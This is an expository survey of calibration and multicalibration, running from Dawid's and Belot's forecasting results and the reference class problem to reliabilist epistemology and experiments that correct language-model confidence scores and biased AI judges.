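Van Fraassen divided forecasts by what they were about. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid allowed almost any division of the days on which a forecaster predicts rain. A tester picks out some of the days and compares the average forecast on those days with the share of them on which it rained. The tester can decide as late as the day before whether to include a given day, and can use anything known by then, including past weather and the forecast itself. If $S_n$ is the set of the first $n$ days chosen, the forecaster passes when

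$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S_n}(y_i-p_i)\;\to\;0 \quad\text{as } n \text{ grows.}$$

The tester may not use the outcome to choose which days to check. Otherwise she could select only the dry days, and every forecaster who gave rain a real chance on those days would fail. The same restriction applies to event types for AI systems. "Questions about drug doses" is a valid type because anyone could sort the questions before seeing the answers. "Questions the system got wrong" is not, because the only confidence that would match the frequency of correct answers is 0%.

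This formula is the weaker condition because it compares averages. A tester can also check the stronger condition by selecting days based on their forecast. For example, the tester can compare averages over all days after a wet day, or check a single stated value by using only those days with a forecast close to 30%.

Dawid describes how such a rule can expose a forecaster who learns nothing except the overall frequency. After $n$ days, $r$ of them wet, this forecaster gives the next day a probability of rain of

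$$\frac{r+1}{n+2}.$$

After 73 wet days out of 365, for example, the forecast is 74/367, or about 20%. If the share of wet days converges in the long run, the forecasts converge to the same value, and the forecaster is calibrated. Dawid suggests checking only the days that follow a wet day. Suppose it rains after 60% of wet days and after 10% of dry ones, which makes 20% of all days wet. The forecaster still forecasts about 20% after a wet day, which is 40 points too low. If yesterday's weather makes no difference to today's, the forecaster passes this check too.

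Dawid proved that people whose probabilities obey the laws of probability must be certain that they will pass every test of this kind in the long run. He found this troubling because forecasters are often miscalibrated in practice, and he thought no realistic forecaster would be so sure of their own calibration. The theorem is about what forecasters must expect of themselves, so it doesn't show that any of them will pass. Dawid also noted that a forecaster who misreports its probabilities to improve its calibration curve may have some success, but isn't guaranteed to pass on other selections of days.

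### What happens if a forecaster passes every test?

Dawid's selection rules pick out "days of a given type" (Belot, 2013), such as even-numbered days or days with a forecast above 90%. Belot explains in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* that each set of rules gives its own version of calibration. One very strict version uses every computable rule, meaning every rule a computer program could apply to past outcomes and the current forecast.

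Dawid (1985) proved in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* that if two forecasters both pass such strict tests, their forecasts must converge in the long run. To see why, suppose that two programs forecast rain from the same weather record, and one keeps giving probabilities at least 10 percentage points higher than the other. A third program could pick out the days on which they differ by that much. The two average forecasts for those days are also at least 10 points apart, so at least one of them doesn't match the share of those days on which it rains, and the program that made it fails the test.

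Plain calibration doesn't have this consequence, since two perfectly calibrated forecasters can disagree about the same day. The strict version also catches a forecaster who says 50% every evening in a place where it rains every other day, because a very simple program can pick out the wet days in advance. If the weather were instead like a series of fair coin tosses, a constant forecast of 50% would be right. It would pass every computable test, and no forecaster working from the same record could do better in the long run.

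Dawid adds that the agreed probabilities depend on the information available. A program that uses only past rainfall may pass every rule based on past rainfall. If testers can also use barometer readings, the same program may fail on days when the pressure is falling.

These results also have a practical limitation because they are about infinite sequences, so a forecaster can fail badly for a thousand days and still pass in the long run. The statistician Joseph Kadane pointed out in a comment published with Dawid's 1982 paper that no finite run of forecasts restricts what happens in the limit.

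A forecaster also can't be guaranteed to succeed on every sequence, even with only two types of day. Belot describes a simple way to defeat any forecaster, which goes back to work published in 1985. The two types are days on which the forecast of snow is at least 50% and days on which it is lower. An adversary who controls the weather makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50%, just as Caie's sentence is true exactly when Annie's credence in it is below 50%. It then never snows on the high-forecast days and always snows on the low-forecast days, so the forecaster can't be calibrated on both.

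Belot proves that an adversary can ruin a forecaster's calibration with only partial control of the weather. Suppose two people take turns to decide the weather, each setting it for as many days as they like before handing over. If one of them wants to ruin the forecaster's calibration, the other can't prevent it. This is why Belot calls failure typical, in a mathematical sense that applies to infinite sequences and doesn't imply that real weather behaves this way. The result matters most when people react to forecasts, as voters or investors might. When a quiz has a fixed answer key, the answers don't depend on the model's confidence, so the adversary has no way to act.

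### Event types in Kim's account of learning

Kim (2024) also uses the term "event type" in *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, but for a different purpose. Kim asks when a machine can learn the objective probability of an event, if there is one, and concludes that it can do so only when it can observe the probability directly. This roughly means working it out from the frequency in a population it has access to.

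Kim distinguishes event types from event tokens. Cloudy weather in Denver is a type, and cloudy weather in Denver on 29 May 2024 is a token of it. She draws the distinction to make sure that the machine gets enough chances to learn. Kim assumes that once a type of event has a probability, tokens of that type keep occurring. In one of her examples, a particular smoker will eventually die, but as long as there are people, forecasters can keep asking whether someone else will get lung cancer from smoking. She uses this assumption to argue that the circumstances that give an event a probability of, say, 30% will recur infinitely often.

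Kim's calibration test doesn't use types. Her test set for 30% contains exactly the days for which the machine's forecast is 30%. Suppose a machine gives a 30% chance of rain after both cloudy and clear mornings, but it actually rains after 50% of the cloudy ones and 10% of the clear ones. If the two are equally common, the machine passes, because it rains on 30% of days overall. Kim would still say that the machine hasn't learned the true probabilities, but her test wouldn't detect the error. She uses types only for the probability of an event and for the assumption that such events recur, so her paper is not a source for the requirement that calibration hold within each type.

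### Stating which checks a forecaster passed

If calibration depends on how one groups the events, a report of good calibration should include the grouping. *One Probability, Two Roles* (Lu, 2026) argues that "the model is calibrated" is an incomplete claim unless it specifies a class of checks and what stays fixed during them. The class of checks can include how the tester divides the probability scale, which groups and contexts are examined separately, and which questions the system may decline. What stays fixed might be the model version and the mix of questions that users ask.

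The fixed conditions matter because a type can run out of cases. Lu considers a forecaster whose every probability is correct given the information available. If its forecasts keep falling forever in a range chosen in advance, such as 75% to 85%, the frequency of the events it forecasts in that range is certain to approach the average forecast there. But forecasts may stop falling in the range if a developer updates a chatbot so that it rarely states 80% confidence, or if users stop asking it medical questions. The tester then has only the answers collected before the change, which may be too few to settle whether "80%" meant 80% for medicine.

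Lu also warns against relying on the average over all forecasts. Even when every forecast is correct in this sense, errors that average out overall do not by themselves show that forecasts match outcomes within each range of probabilities or each group. In Lu's terms, forecaster A is calibrated with respect to a single check over all 1,000 statements. It is not calibrated with respect to a class that checks easy and hard questions separately, because its probabilities are 30 points too low on the easy ones and 30 points too high on the hard ones.

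## How are many overlapping event types tested and corrected at once?

A question can be medical, in French and hard, so a tester who examines all three types has to include it in three checks. Multicalibration requires a forecaster to be approximately calibrated on every event type in a list, even when the types overlap. It was introduced with a procedure that finds the event types on which a forecaster fails and shifts its probabilities until it passes. Researchers have since applied such procedures to the confidence of language models, and the best versions greatly improve on uncorrected confidence. Their benefit over fitting one ordinary correction to all answers ranges from almost nothing to a large reduction in error, depending on the event types.

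### A tolerance for every group

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as a protection against discrimination. One of its examples is a lender that gives every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. Even if that number is the community's average, the lender refuses members who are likely to repay along with the rest. If the lender can identify those members from its data, requiring calibration on them as a separate group raises their forecasts.

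Calibration on every possible group would require perfect forecasts, which nobody can learn from a small sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only on groups that a simple computation can pick out from the available data, such as people who share four recorded attributes. There can still be a very large number of these groups, and one person can belong to many of them.

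The definition also allows some error. Let $\alpha$ be the tolerance, for example 0.05. A forecaster is $\alpha$-calibrated on a group $S$ if we can set aside at most a share $\alpha$ of the group so that the remaining cases $S'$ satisfy

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y\mid p(x)=v,\;x\in S'\,]-v\,\bigr|\le\alpha \quad\text{for every value } v \text{ used within } S'.$$

It is $\alpha$-multicalibrated if this holds for every group on the list. The original formula uses each person's true probability instead of the outcome $y$, which makes little difference when there are many cases.

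To handle values that the forecaster rarely uses, the procedure sorts forecasts into bins of width $\lambda$ and ignores any bin that holds less than a share $\alpha\lambda$ of the group's cases. With a tolerance $\alpha$ of 0.05 and ten bins, it ignores bins with less than 0.5% of the group's cases, so it ignores at most 5% of the group in total. Each group must also contain at least a share $\gamma$ of all cases.

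A later version of the definition gives small groups less weight instead of excluding them. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, multiply the average squared gap between forecast and frequency within a group by the group's share of all cases, and require the result to be below $\alpha$. A group with 1% of the cases can therefore have a squared gap 50 times as large as a group with half of them. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the limit for the 1% group is a squared gap of 1, which rules out almost nothing. A forecaster reported to be multicalibrated may therefore still be poorly calibrated on rare types of question.

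### The correction procedure

Call the cases in one group whose forecasts fall in one bin a cell. The procedure of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues works as follows:

1. Start with any forecaster, such as one that says 50% every time.
2. Look for a sufficiently large cell in which the average forecast differs from the observed frequency by more than the tolerance.
3. Add the difference to every forecast in that cell, cutting off any result below 0 or above 1.
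4. Repeat until no such cell is left.

Forecaster A gave 60% to all 1,000 statements. It needs two corrections, one for the 500 easy statements, of which 90% are true, and one for the 500 hard statements, of which 30% are true.

| Step | Forecast for easy statements | Forecast for hard statements | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| Raise the easy statements by 30 points | 90% | 60% | 0.195 |
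| Lower the hard statements by 30 points | 90% | 30% | 0.150 |

The corrected forecaster passes on both groups, although it merely states the average for each type.

These two groups don't overlap, so correcting one doesn't affect the other. Overlapping groups can require several rounds of correction. Suppose a system answers 400 questions, 100 of each kind in the table below, and states 60% confidence in every answer. The table shows how often it is right.

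| | In French | In other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 30% | 50% |
| Not medical | 70% | 90% |

The list contains two groups, medical questions and French questions. Medical answers are right 40% of the time, so the first correction lowers their probabilities to 40%. The French questions now at 40% are the medical ones, and only 30% of their answers are right, so the second correction lowers them to 30%. This leaves the medical group miscalibrated again, because the medical questions still at 40% are those in other languages, and half of their answers are right. The procedure raises these to 50%. It also raises the French questions outside medicine from 60% to 70%. The last 100 questions belong to neither group, so they stay at 60% even though 90% of their answers are right. Adding a group that contains all the questions would fix them.

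The procedure records each correction. For a new question, the system works out which groups the question belongs to and applies the same corrections in the same order. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the size of the resulting program depends mainly on how hard it is to tell whether a question belongs to a group, not on how many groups there are.

### Why the procedure stops

Since one correction can undo another, the procedure might seem liable to go round in circles. It can't, because every correction lowers the Brier score. Let $\delta$ be the observed frequency in a cell minus the average forecast there. Adding $\delta$ to each of the cell's $n$ forecasts changes its average squared error by

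$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\bigl[(y_i-p_i-\delta)^2-(y_i-p_i)^2\bigr]=\delta^2-2\delta\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(y_i-p_i)=-\delta^2.$$

If the cell holds a share $w$ of all cases, the overall Brier score falls by $w\delta^2$. In the run with forecaster A, each correction moved the forecasts for half the statements by 0.3, so each lowered the score by $0.5\times 0.3^2=0.045$. Limiting corrected forecasts to the range from 0 to 1 can only lower the score further.

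The procedure makes a correction only if the gap exceeds $\alpha$ and the cell holds at least a share $\alpha\lambda\gamma$ of all cases. Each correction therefore lowers the Brier score by more than $\alpha^3\lambda\gamma$, and the score can't go below 0. A forecaster that starts at 50% for everything has a score of 0.25. With a tolerance of 0.05, ten bins and groups of at least a tenth of the cases, it needs fewer than 200,000 corrections in the worst case, and most runs should end far sooner. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a bound of the same form that allows for errors in estimating the frequencies.

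This argument also shows that multicalibration needn't reduce accuracy, as some other fairness conditions do. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine forecasts of an 80% chance of rain for ten days in one city and 20% for ten days in another, followed by eight wet days in the first and two in the second. The forecasts were calibrated in both cities. But the forecasts for sunny days were much higher in the first city, and a rule requiring them to be equal across the cities would make the forecasts worse. Gopalan and Hu describe a stronger result, that multicalibration on a rich enough list of groups guarantees low losses under many different ways of penalizing errors, so it can serve users with different needs.

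Searching for a faulty cell can be slow, because the basic procedure may have to check every group on the list. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no shortcut works for all lists. The observed frequencies also come from a sample, so a correction in a small cell may fit chance variation and make forecasts for new cases worse.

### Topic groups for language models

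A loan application records the applicant's attributes, but a question typed into a chatbot comes without labels, so researchers have to construct the groups. Detommaso and colleagues did this in two ways. They clustered questions by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts have similar numbers. They also asked the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it involves mathematics.

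Detommaso and colleagues tested four open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. They asked each model whether its answer was true or false and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two words to get an initial confidence score. They then corrected the scores with and without groups. Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with the share of that bin's answers that were right. Linear scaling fits one smooth curve to all answers. The table shows results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The last column is the average of the squared gaps they report for 16 MMLU topics.

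| Method | Uses groups? | Brier score | Mean squared gap within topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | 0.305 | 0.091 |
| Histogram binning | No | 0.230 | 0.032 |
| Linear scaling | No | 0.228 | 0.027 |
| Basic multicalibration | Yes | 0.252 | 0.041 |
| Improved multicalibration | Yes | 0.225 | 0.023 |

The basic procedure overfitted, and its Brier score was worse than that of either groupless method on all six sets of questions. The improved version corrects larger cells, each covering every forecast above or below some value. It also fits a curve within each cell instead of applying a constant shift, and it stops when the Brier score on separate data no longer improves. These changes made it competitive, but its Brier score was never more than 0.0034 better than that of the better groupless method. The improved version's typical gap within MMLU topics was still about 15 percentage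 points, compared with 16 for linear scaling and 30 before correction. Detommaso and colleagues call the improvements over existing methods substantial, but most of the gain came from calibrating the scores at all.

On MathQA, a set of math problems, the improved version and three simpler methods all scored between 0.1727 and 0.1728. A forecaster that gave 22% every time would have scored the same. The initial scores evidently contained almost no information about which answers were right, and the groups didn't add any.

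Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, report a larger advantage from correcting groups separately. They used embeddings to sort question-answer pairs into regions that don't overlap, so their method is type-relative calibration without overlapping types. They then fitted a separate correction in each region. The most successful version also used data from other regions when a region had little of its own. On MMLU, with the Mistral model stating its confidence as a number, the average gap within regions was 0.639 before correction. Platt scaling, which fits one S-shaped curve to all answers, reduced it to 0.258, and the regional method to 0.149. For Gemma, another open model, the figures were 0.636, 0.228 and 0.151.

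The regional method had an advantage on this measure because Manggala and colleagues fitted and tested it on the same regions. They also measured the accuracy of answers above a confidence threshold, averaged over thresholds. For Mistral, the regional method scored 0.306, compared with 0.255 for the uncorrected confidence and 0.126 for Platt scaling. Platt scaling normally leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so its low score probably reflects smaller confidence numbers rather than a worse ranking.

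### Groups based on the model's reasoning

Errors can also cancel within a topic. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives a clear example from Qwen3-8B's answers to MMLU questions on computer security. After correction by topic, answers in the 70–80% confidence range had an average confidence of 76.1%, and 74.7% of them were right. But only 50.0% were right when the model had seriously considered more than one answer in its written reasoning, compared with 90.6% of the others, although average confidence was almost the same in both groups. The range contained fewer than 100 answers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

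Fedorova and colleagues therefore added groups based on the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. A second model, Gemma4-31B, read each piece of reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or corrected an earlier claim. Gemma4-31B was given neither the correct answer nor the confidence score. The topic groups came from clustering, and 38% of MMLU questions belonged to more than one topic. The table gives Brier scores on questions not used for fitting. The second row, added for comparison, is calculated from the model's accuracy on each test.

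| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| The base rate every time | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Histogram binning, no groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

The uncorrected scores were worse than a constant forecast on all four tests. Histogram binning barely beat the constant on the two versions of MMLU, so the single correction did little more there than supply the base rate. Groups helped, and using both topic and reasoning groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with topics alone. Reasoning groups were more useful than topics on every test except PopQA, a set of short factual questions.

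Reasoning groups improved calibration within topics even when the procedure had no information about topics. On PopQA, the squared gap in the worst topic fell from 0.436 with histogram binning to 0.192 with reasoning groups. Topic groups reduced it to 0.090, which still corresponds to a typical gap of 30 points. Label quality also matters. When the much smaller Qwen3-4B answered the ten questions, reasoning groups alone no longer consistently beat topic groups, but adding them to topic groups still helped on all four tests.

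Adding groups doesn't always help, because the procedure makes the most valuable correction first and can then stop with errors it would otherwise have corrected. In an example from Fedorova and colleagues, three equally common kinds of case have true probabilities of 100%, 0% and 60%, and a forecaster gives them 20%, 80% and 20%. If the only group contains the first two kinds, the procedure moves them to 100% and 0%, and the Brier score falls from 0.56 to 0.13. If a group containing all three kinds is added, the most valuable first correction is to move both kinds at 20% up to 80%, the average of their true probabilities. All three kinds then have the same forecast, the remaining error is within the example's tolerance, and the procedure stops with a Brier score of 0.32.

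Corrections can also fail on new kinds of question. Qwen3-8B got 21% of PopQA questions right and 83% of MMLU questions. When Fedorova and colleagues fitted the corrections on PopQA and applied them to MMLU, the Brier score was 0.432 with topic groups and 0.269 with topic and reasoning groups together, both worse than the 0.233 with no correction. In the other 11 pairings of the four tests, using both kinds of group beat no correction. Reasoning groups alone usually transferred best, perhaps because "expresses uncertainty" means about the same on any test, while a topic cluster from one test may not fit another.

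### Biased AI judges

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two answers a person would prefer. These judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, and answers from their own model family. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each of these biases as miscalibration within a group. For example, if a judge gives longer answers an 80% chance of being preferred and people prefer only 65% of them, its probabilities for that group are 15 points too high.

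The researchers asked Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, how confident it was that people would prefer the first of two answers, and compared its confidence with human preferences in five datasets. Their method, CallM, looks for groups by itself, using the model's confidence and the difference between the embeddings of the two answers. The alternatives included asking the model twice with the answers swapped, mixing the two answers in one prompt, and adjusting for length.

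CallM reduced the error from position, length and family bias by a median of about 64%, 60% and 46%. The best reductions by the other methods were about 36%, 22% and 31%. CallM had the lowest error in 11 of the 14 combinations of dataset and bias that could be checked, and the three exceptions were all on the two smallest datasets. CallM needs examples labelled with human preferences, which methods such as swapping the answers don't. But in all 14 combinations, it also beat groupless calibration methods that used the same labels.

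Giving CallM explicit groups for the three known biases reduced the error from length bias by another 32% on average. Explicit groups can help because a procedure can correct only errors related to something in its input, and embeddings may not show clearly which answer came first.

The corrections also made the judge more accurate, by about 4.6 percentage points on average. A correction changes the judge's choice only when it moves a probability across 50%. Suppose the judge gives a 55% probability that people prefer the first answer, in cases where they prefer it 40% of the time. Correcting the probability to 40% makes the judge choose the second answer, which is right in 60% of these cases instead of 40%.

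### Models that need little correction

Some well-trained models gain little from a separate multicalibration step. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in which isotonic regression, which fits a single rising curve to all forecasts, gave better multicalibration on some tasks than a group-by-group correction fitted to held-back training data. Holding back data leaves less to train the original model, so the correction has to make up for a weaker model.

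However, an ordinary correction can greatly increase multicalibration error. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) reports results for a model that makes predictions from US census data about laptop computers. Isotonic regression lowered the model's multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032, while Platt scaling raised it from 0.047 to 0.406.

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) explains why training alone might be enough, using an argument closely related to the one for why the correction procedure stops. If a network's forecasts are off by $\delta$ in a cell with a share $w$ of the cases, adding a small component that recognises the cell and shifts the forecasts would lower the squared error by $w\delta^2$. So if a network already has nearly the lowest error possible, even compared with slightly larger networks, it can't have a large gap in any big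 cell that a small component could recognise.

This reasoning applies to forecasts optimised through training for accuracy on the event in question. In the tests by Fedorova and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's initial scores were far from optimised, since a constant forecast did better every time.

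## Which event types should count?

A forecaster can pass a test that divides questions by topic and fail one that divides the same questions by language, so a tester needs a reason for choosing one list of types over another. Philosophers who study justified belief have proposed dividing forecasts by the process that produced them or by the evidence behind them, but neither proposal determines how fine the division should be. Grouping events by how much the user has at stake is more practical. Calibration within those groups lets users predict how well their decisions will turn out in total.

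### One event, many classes

Angelina Jolie has said that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, presumes that the figure came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation. Doctors who sorted their patients differently might have given her another number, because she also belonged to many other classes, such as women her age. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

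Whether a forecaster passes a calibration test can also depend on the choice of class. The system in the earlier example is right on 30% of medical questions in French, 50% of medical questions in other languages, 70% of non-medical questions in French and 90% of the rest, with 100 questions of each kind. The table shows two ways it could state its confidence, and how far each is from the observed frequency.

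| Stated confidence | Medical | Not medical | French | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% if medical, 80% if not | correct | correct | 10 points too high | 10 points too low |
| 50% if in French, 70% if not | 20 points too high | 20 points too low | correct | correct |

A tester who divides the questions by topic would pass the system in the top row and fail the one in the bottom row, while a tester who divides them by language would do the opposite. Requiring calibration on both lists would fail both systems, but someone could propose a third list, such as questions with and without numbers in them. If testers keep dividing until every question has its own type, only probabilities of 0% and 100% can match the frequencies.

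### The same information in different questions

The result also depends on how the tester turns information into questions. The forum post *What is calibration?* shows this with a forecaster who knows only that a number will be picked at random between 0 and 1. A small version of its example follows.

One tester asks whether the number is below 0.01, below 0.02, and so on up to 0.99. The forecaster correctly answers 1%, 2%, and so on up to 99%. If the number turns out to be 0.425, the statements with thresholds of 0.43 or more are true and the rest are false. None of the statements given about 30% are true, and all of those given about 70% are. If each probability forms its own group, the ECE is 0.26, and it would be at least 0.25 for any other number.

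Another tester asks ten questions about each decimal place of the same number: whether the digit is between 0 and 6, whether it is between 1 and 7, and so on, wrapping around from 9 to 0. Each range covers seven of the ten possible digits, so the forecaster says 70% every time. Every digit falls in exactly seven of the ten ranges, so the answer is yes to 70% of the questions and the ECE is 0, whatever the number is. Pairing every statement with its negation has the same effect for a forecaster who always says 50%, because exactly one statement in each pair is true.

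The forecaster knew the same thing in both tests and gave the right probability every time. The threshold questions produced a terrible score because their answers all depend on one fact. Real questions can also share a cause. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 companies a 5% chance of failing next year. The post supposes a 4% chance of an economic downturn, in which a company would have a 70% chance of failing, compared with 2.3% otherwise. The overall chance for each company is

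$$0.04\times 0.70+0.96\times 0.023\approx 0.05,$$

so the forecaster is right. But about two of the 100 companies will fail if there is no downturn, and about 70 if there is one. The forecaster will look too pessimistic in most years and far too optimistic in a few. Dividing the companies by industry wouldn't help, because the downturn affects all of them.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that a calibration curve is useless for correcting a forecaster's probabilities unless the survey behind it accounts for the connections between its questions. After a normal year, a correction that ignored those connections would lower the forecaster's 5% to 2%, leaving out the risk of a downturn. In the forum post's more extreme case, someone who has seen the random number turn out to be 0.425 could replace every probability below 42.5% with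 0% and every higher one with 100%. That would have been perfect for the questions just asked, but it would ruin forecasts of the next random number.

Seidenfeld also warned that rewarding calibration over a short run tempts forecasters to rely on a broad class even when they have evidence about a narrower one, because the frequency in the broad class is easier to predict. An analyst who has read a company's accounts might still report the 5% rate for companies in general.

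The post recommends asking about the common cause separately. The forecaster would give one probability for a downturn and two for each company, one if there is a downturn and one if there isn't. If it is too late for that, the tester can keep only one question from each linked group. AI tests that ask ten questions about one document need the same care. A model that misreads the document may get all ten wrong, so the ten answers can provide little more evidence than one.

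### Dividing forecasts by the process behind them

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and belief, face a similar choice of class. Reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually leads to true beliefs, as eyesight does and wishful thinking doesn't. A 60% degree of belief, or credence, is neither true nor false, so reliabilists need another way to measure the success of processes that produce credences.

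Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* (2015), proposes calibration. To measure a process, we collect all the claims to which it assigns credences, both in fact and in situations that could easily have arisen. We then group them by credence and calculate

$$\sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}\,(r_j-b_j)^2,$$

where $n_j$ of the $N$ claims received credence $b_j$ and a share $r_j$ of those claims is true. A perfectly reliable process scores 0. In effect, the event type is everything that one process produces.

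Dunn rejects the average Brier score as a measure of reliability because it favours processes that deal with predictable events. In his example, one birdwatcher sees a patch of red in a tree and is 70% confident that it is a cardinal, and it is one 70% of the time. Another sees a patch of blue and is only 60% confident that it is a blue jay, although it is one 95% of the time. The cardinal watcher's average Brier score is 0.21 and the blue jay watcher's is 0.17. Lower scores are better, so the Brier score ranks the blue jay watcher higher, even though the cardinal watcher's confidence is better judged. Calibration ranks the cardinal watcher higher.

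Goldman considered calibration as a measure of reliability in 1986 but rejected it. A person can be perfectly calibrated by giving every claim the base rate, such as 70%, and he thought it wrong to call her perfectly reliable for that. Dunn replies that we must also consider the claims she could easily have had opinions about. If the 70% is a coincidence, it won't hold for those claims, and she will be poorly calibrated. He compares her to a student whose professor lies to every other visitor. The student may have arrived at the right moment every time so far, but asking that professor is still not a reliable way to learn things.

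Dunn's reply doesn't affect someone who states a stable base rate. He accepts that a person with 50% credence in every claim and its negation is perfectly reliable. He compares her to someone who sees a tiger running towards her and concludes only that there either is or isn't a tiger. That belief is useless in the circumstances, but it isn't unreliable.

A harder case for Dunn involves two processes for diagnosing a broken finger. One detects swelling and gives every swollen finger a 70% chance of being broken. The other also takes pain into account, giving 90% when there is a lot and 50% when there is little. Of 100 patients with swelling, 45 of the 50 in great pain and 25 of the 50 in little pain have a broken finger. If these proportions are stable, both processes are perfectly calibrated, but any doctor would prefer the one that takes pain into account.

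Pettigrew (2017), in the blog post *What is justified credence?*, calls this the Graining Problem. Calibration alone doesn't require a process to divide its cases finely enough. Dunn answers that reliability is only one of the qualities we want. He adds that a doctor who could use either process would be more justified in relying on the one that considers pain, because it uses all of the other's evidence and more.

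### Dividing forecasts by the evidence behind them

Tang's *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* (2016) builds this demand for evidence into its definition of justification. His example is a forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain every day because that is the city's base rate. If she ignores measurements that point strongly to rain, her credence of 20% is no longer justified, however well calibrated she is.

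Tang therefore judges a credence by its ground, meaning the evidence the person actually used. A credence of $x$ in a claim is justified if it meets two conditions:

1. Credences that rest on the same ground are about true claims in roughly a share $x$ of cases.
2. The person has no more inclusive ground for which that share would be clearly different.

The frequencies cover hypothetical cases as well as real ones, so a credence of 50% in heads can be justified even for a coin that someone will toss only once. The second condition is needed for cases such as someone who seems to see an elephant but ignores her memory of taking a drug that causes hallucinations of elephants. What she sees would normally justify a high credence that an elephant is there, but it doesn't when combined with that memory.

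Pettigrew (2018), in a paper also called *What is justified credence?*, explains the condition with an urn that holds 50 white and 50 black balls, numbered from 1 to 100. You draw ball 73 and see that it is white. If you consider only the number, a 50% credence that the ball is white matches the frequency, because half the balls are white. But given everything you have seen, including its colour, the ball is almost certainly white.

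This approach separates a forecaster who lacks information from one who neglects it. Someone who hasn't seen the ball's colour is right to say 50%. The distinction is harder to apply to AI systems, because someone has to decide what evidence a system has. Damani and colleagues trained one model only for correct answers, and its word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did. If those probabilities count as evidence the model had, it neglected some of that evidence when it stated its confidence.

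Pettigrew also found a problem with Tang's second condition. Suppose a friend sees the result of a fair die roll. He tells you that the number is less than 4 and, separately, that it is greater than 1. He tells someone else that it is 2 or 3. You both have a credence of 50% that the number is even, based only on the die being fair. Tang's condition rejects your credence because "less than 4" is one of your grounds, and given that ground alone, the chance of an even number is one in three. It accepts the other person's credence, even though you both learned the same thing.

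Pettigrew concludes that there are two kinds of justification. One requires a credence to match the ground it rests on, and the other requires it to match the most inclusive ground the person has. A credence of 50% that ball 73 is white has only the first kind. He also argues that once Dunn's processes are defined by their grounds, exactly the same credences are justified under Dunn's and Tang's theories.

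However, neither theory explains why anyone should want justified credences. In a blog post, Pettigrew proposes that a justified credence is the one with the highest expected accuracy, given the most inclusive ground the person has. His account gives the same results as both theories and connects justification to getting things right.

Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, objects that under all three theories a person can have fully justified credences that break the laws of probability. He wants to combine reliabilism with those laws. Any such theory still needs a rule for which situations are similar enough to count when measuring reliability. The two common options Beddor describes are situations close to the actual one and situations in which a person's abilities are working under normal conditions.

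### How broad should a process or a ground be?

Conee and Feldman press the question these theories leave open in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). In their example, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near his house. The process that produced his belief could be classed as perception, vision, or seeing a maple tree on a sunny afternoon. Each type may have a different success rate, and it seems arbitrary to choose one to determine whether his belief is justified.

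Tang's theory has the same problem with grounds. In his example, Ida hears her biology teacher say that Darwin was born in 1809 and gives this a credence of 90%. Her ground could be hearing a person say it, hearing a teacher say it, or hearing her biology teacher say it in a low voice. Tang borrows a reply from the philosopher William Alston, who appealed to the psychological mechanism that produced the belief. If Ida's mind responds in the same way to anything her biology teacher says about Darwin, all of those statements count and the pitch of the teacher's voice doesn't matter. Tang acknowledges that the reply assumes that one definite mechanism produces each belief, and he doesn't claim to have fully solved the problem.

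The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008, revised 2021) describes several other replies, including James Beebe's proposal to divide the cases until no further division makes a statistical difference. Critics answered that this rule either fails to pick out a single type or makes every process perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. In Dawid's example of a place where it rains every other day, the rule would separate the wet days from the dry ones. Only forecasts of 100% on wet days and 0% on dry days would then be calibrated, so calibration would require perfect knowledge.

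Juan Comesaña replied that the problem isn't specific to reliabilism. Every theory of justification needs an account of what a belief is based on, and any such account raises the same question about how broadly to describe the basis.

Erik Olsson replies by using the categories that people naturally choose. In an experiment on naming objects, at least 530 of 540 responses used the same middle-level word, such as "dog" instead of "animal" or "labrador". If people describe the sources of beliefs in a similar way, most will say that Smith used his eyesight. For AI answers, the equivalent middle level might be "medical questions", which is narrower than "questions" and broader than "questions about the dose of one drug for patients over 80". Natural categories give testers a convenient place to start, but they can still hide large errors, as Fedorova and colleagues found with computer security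 questions.

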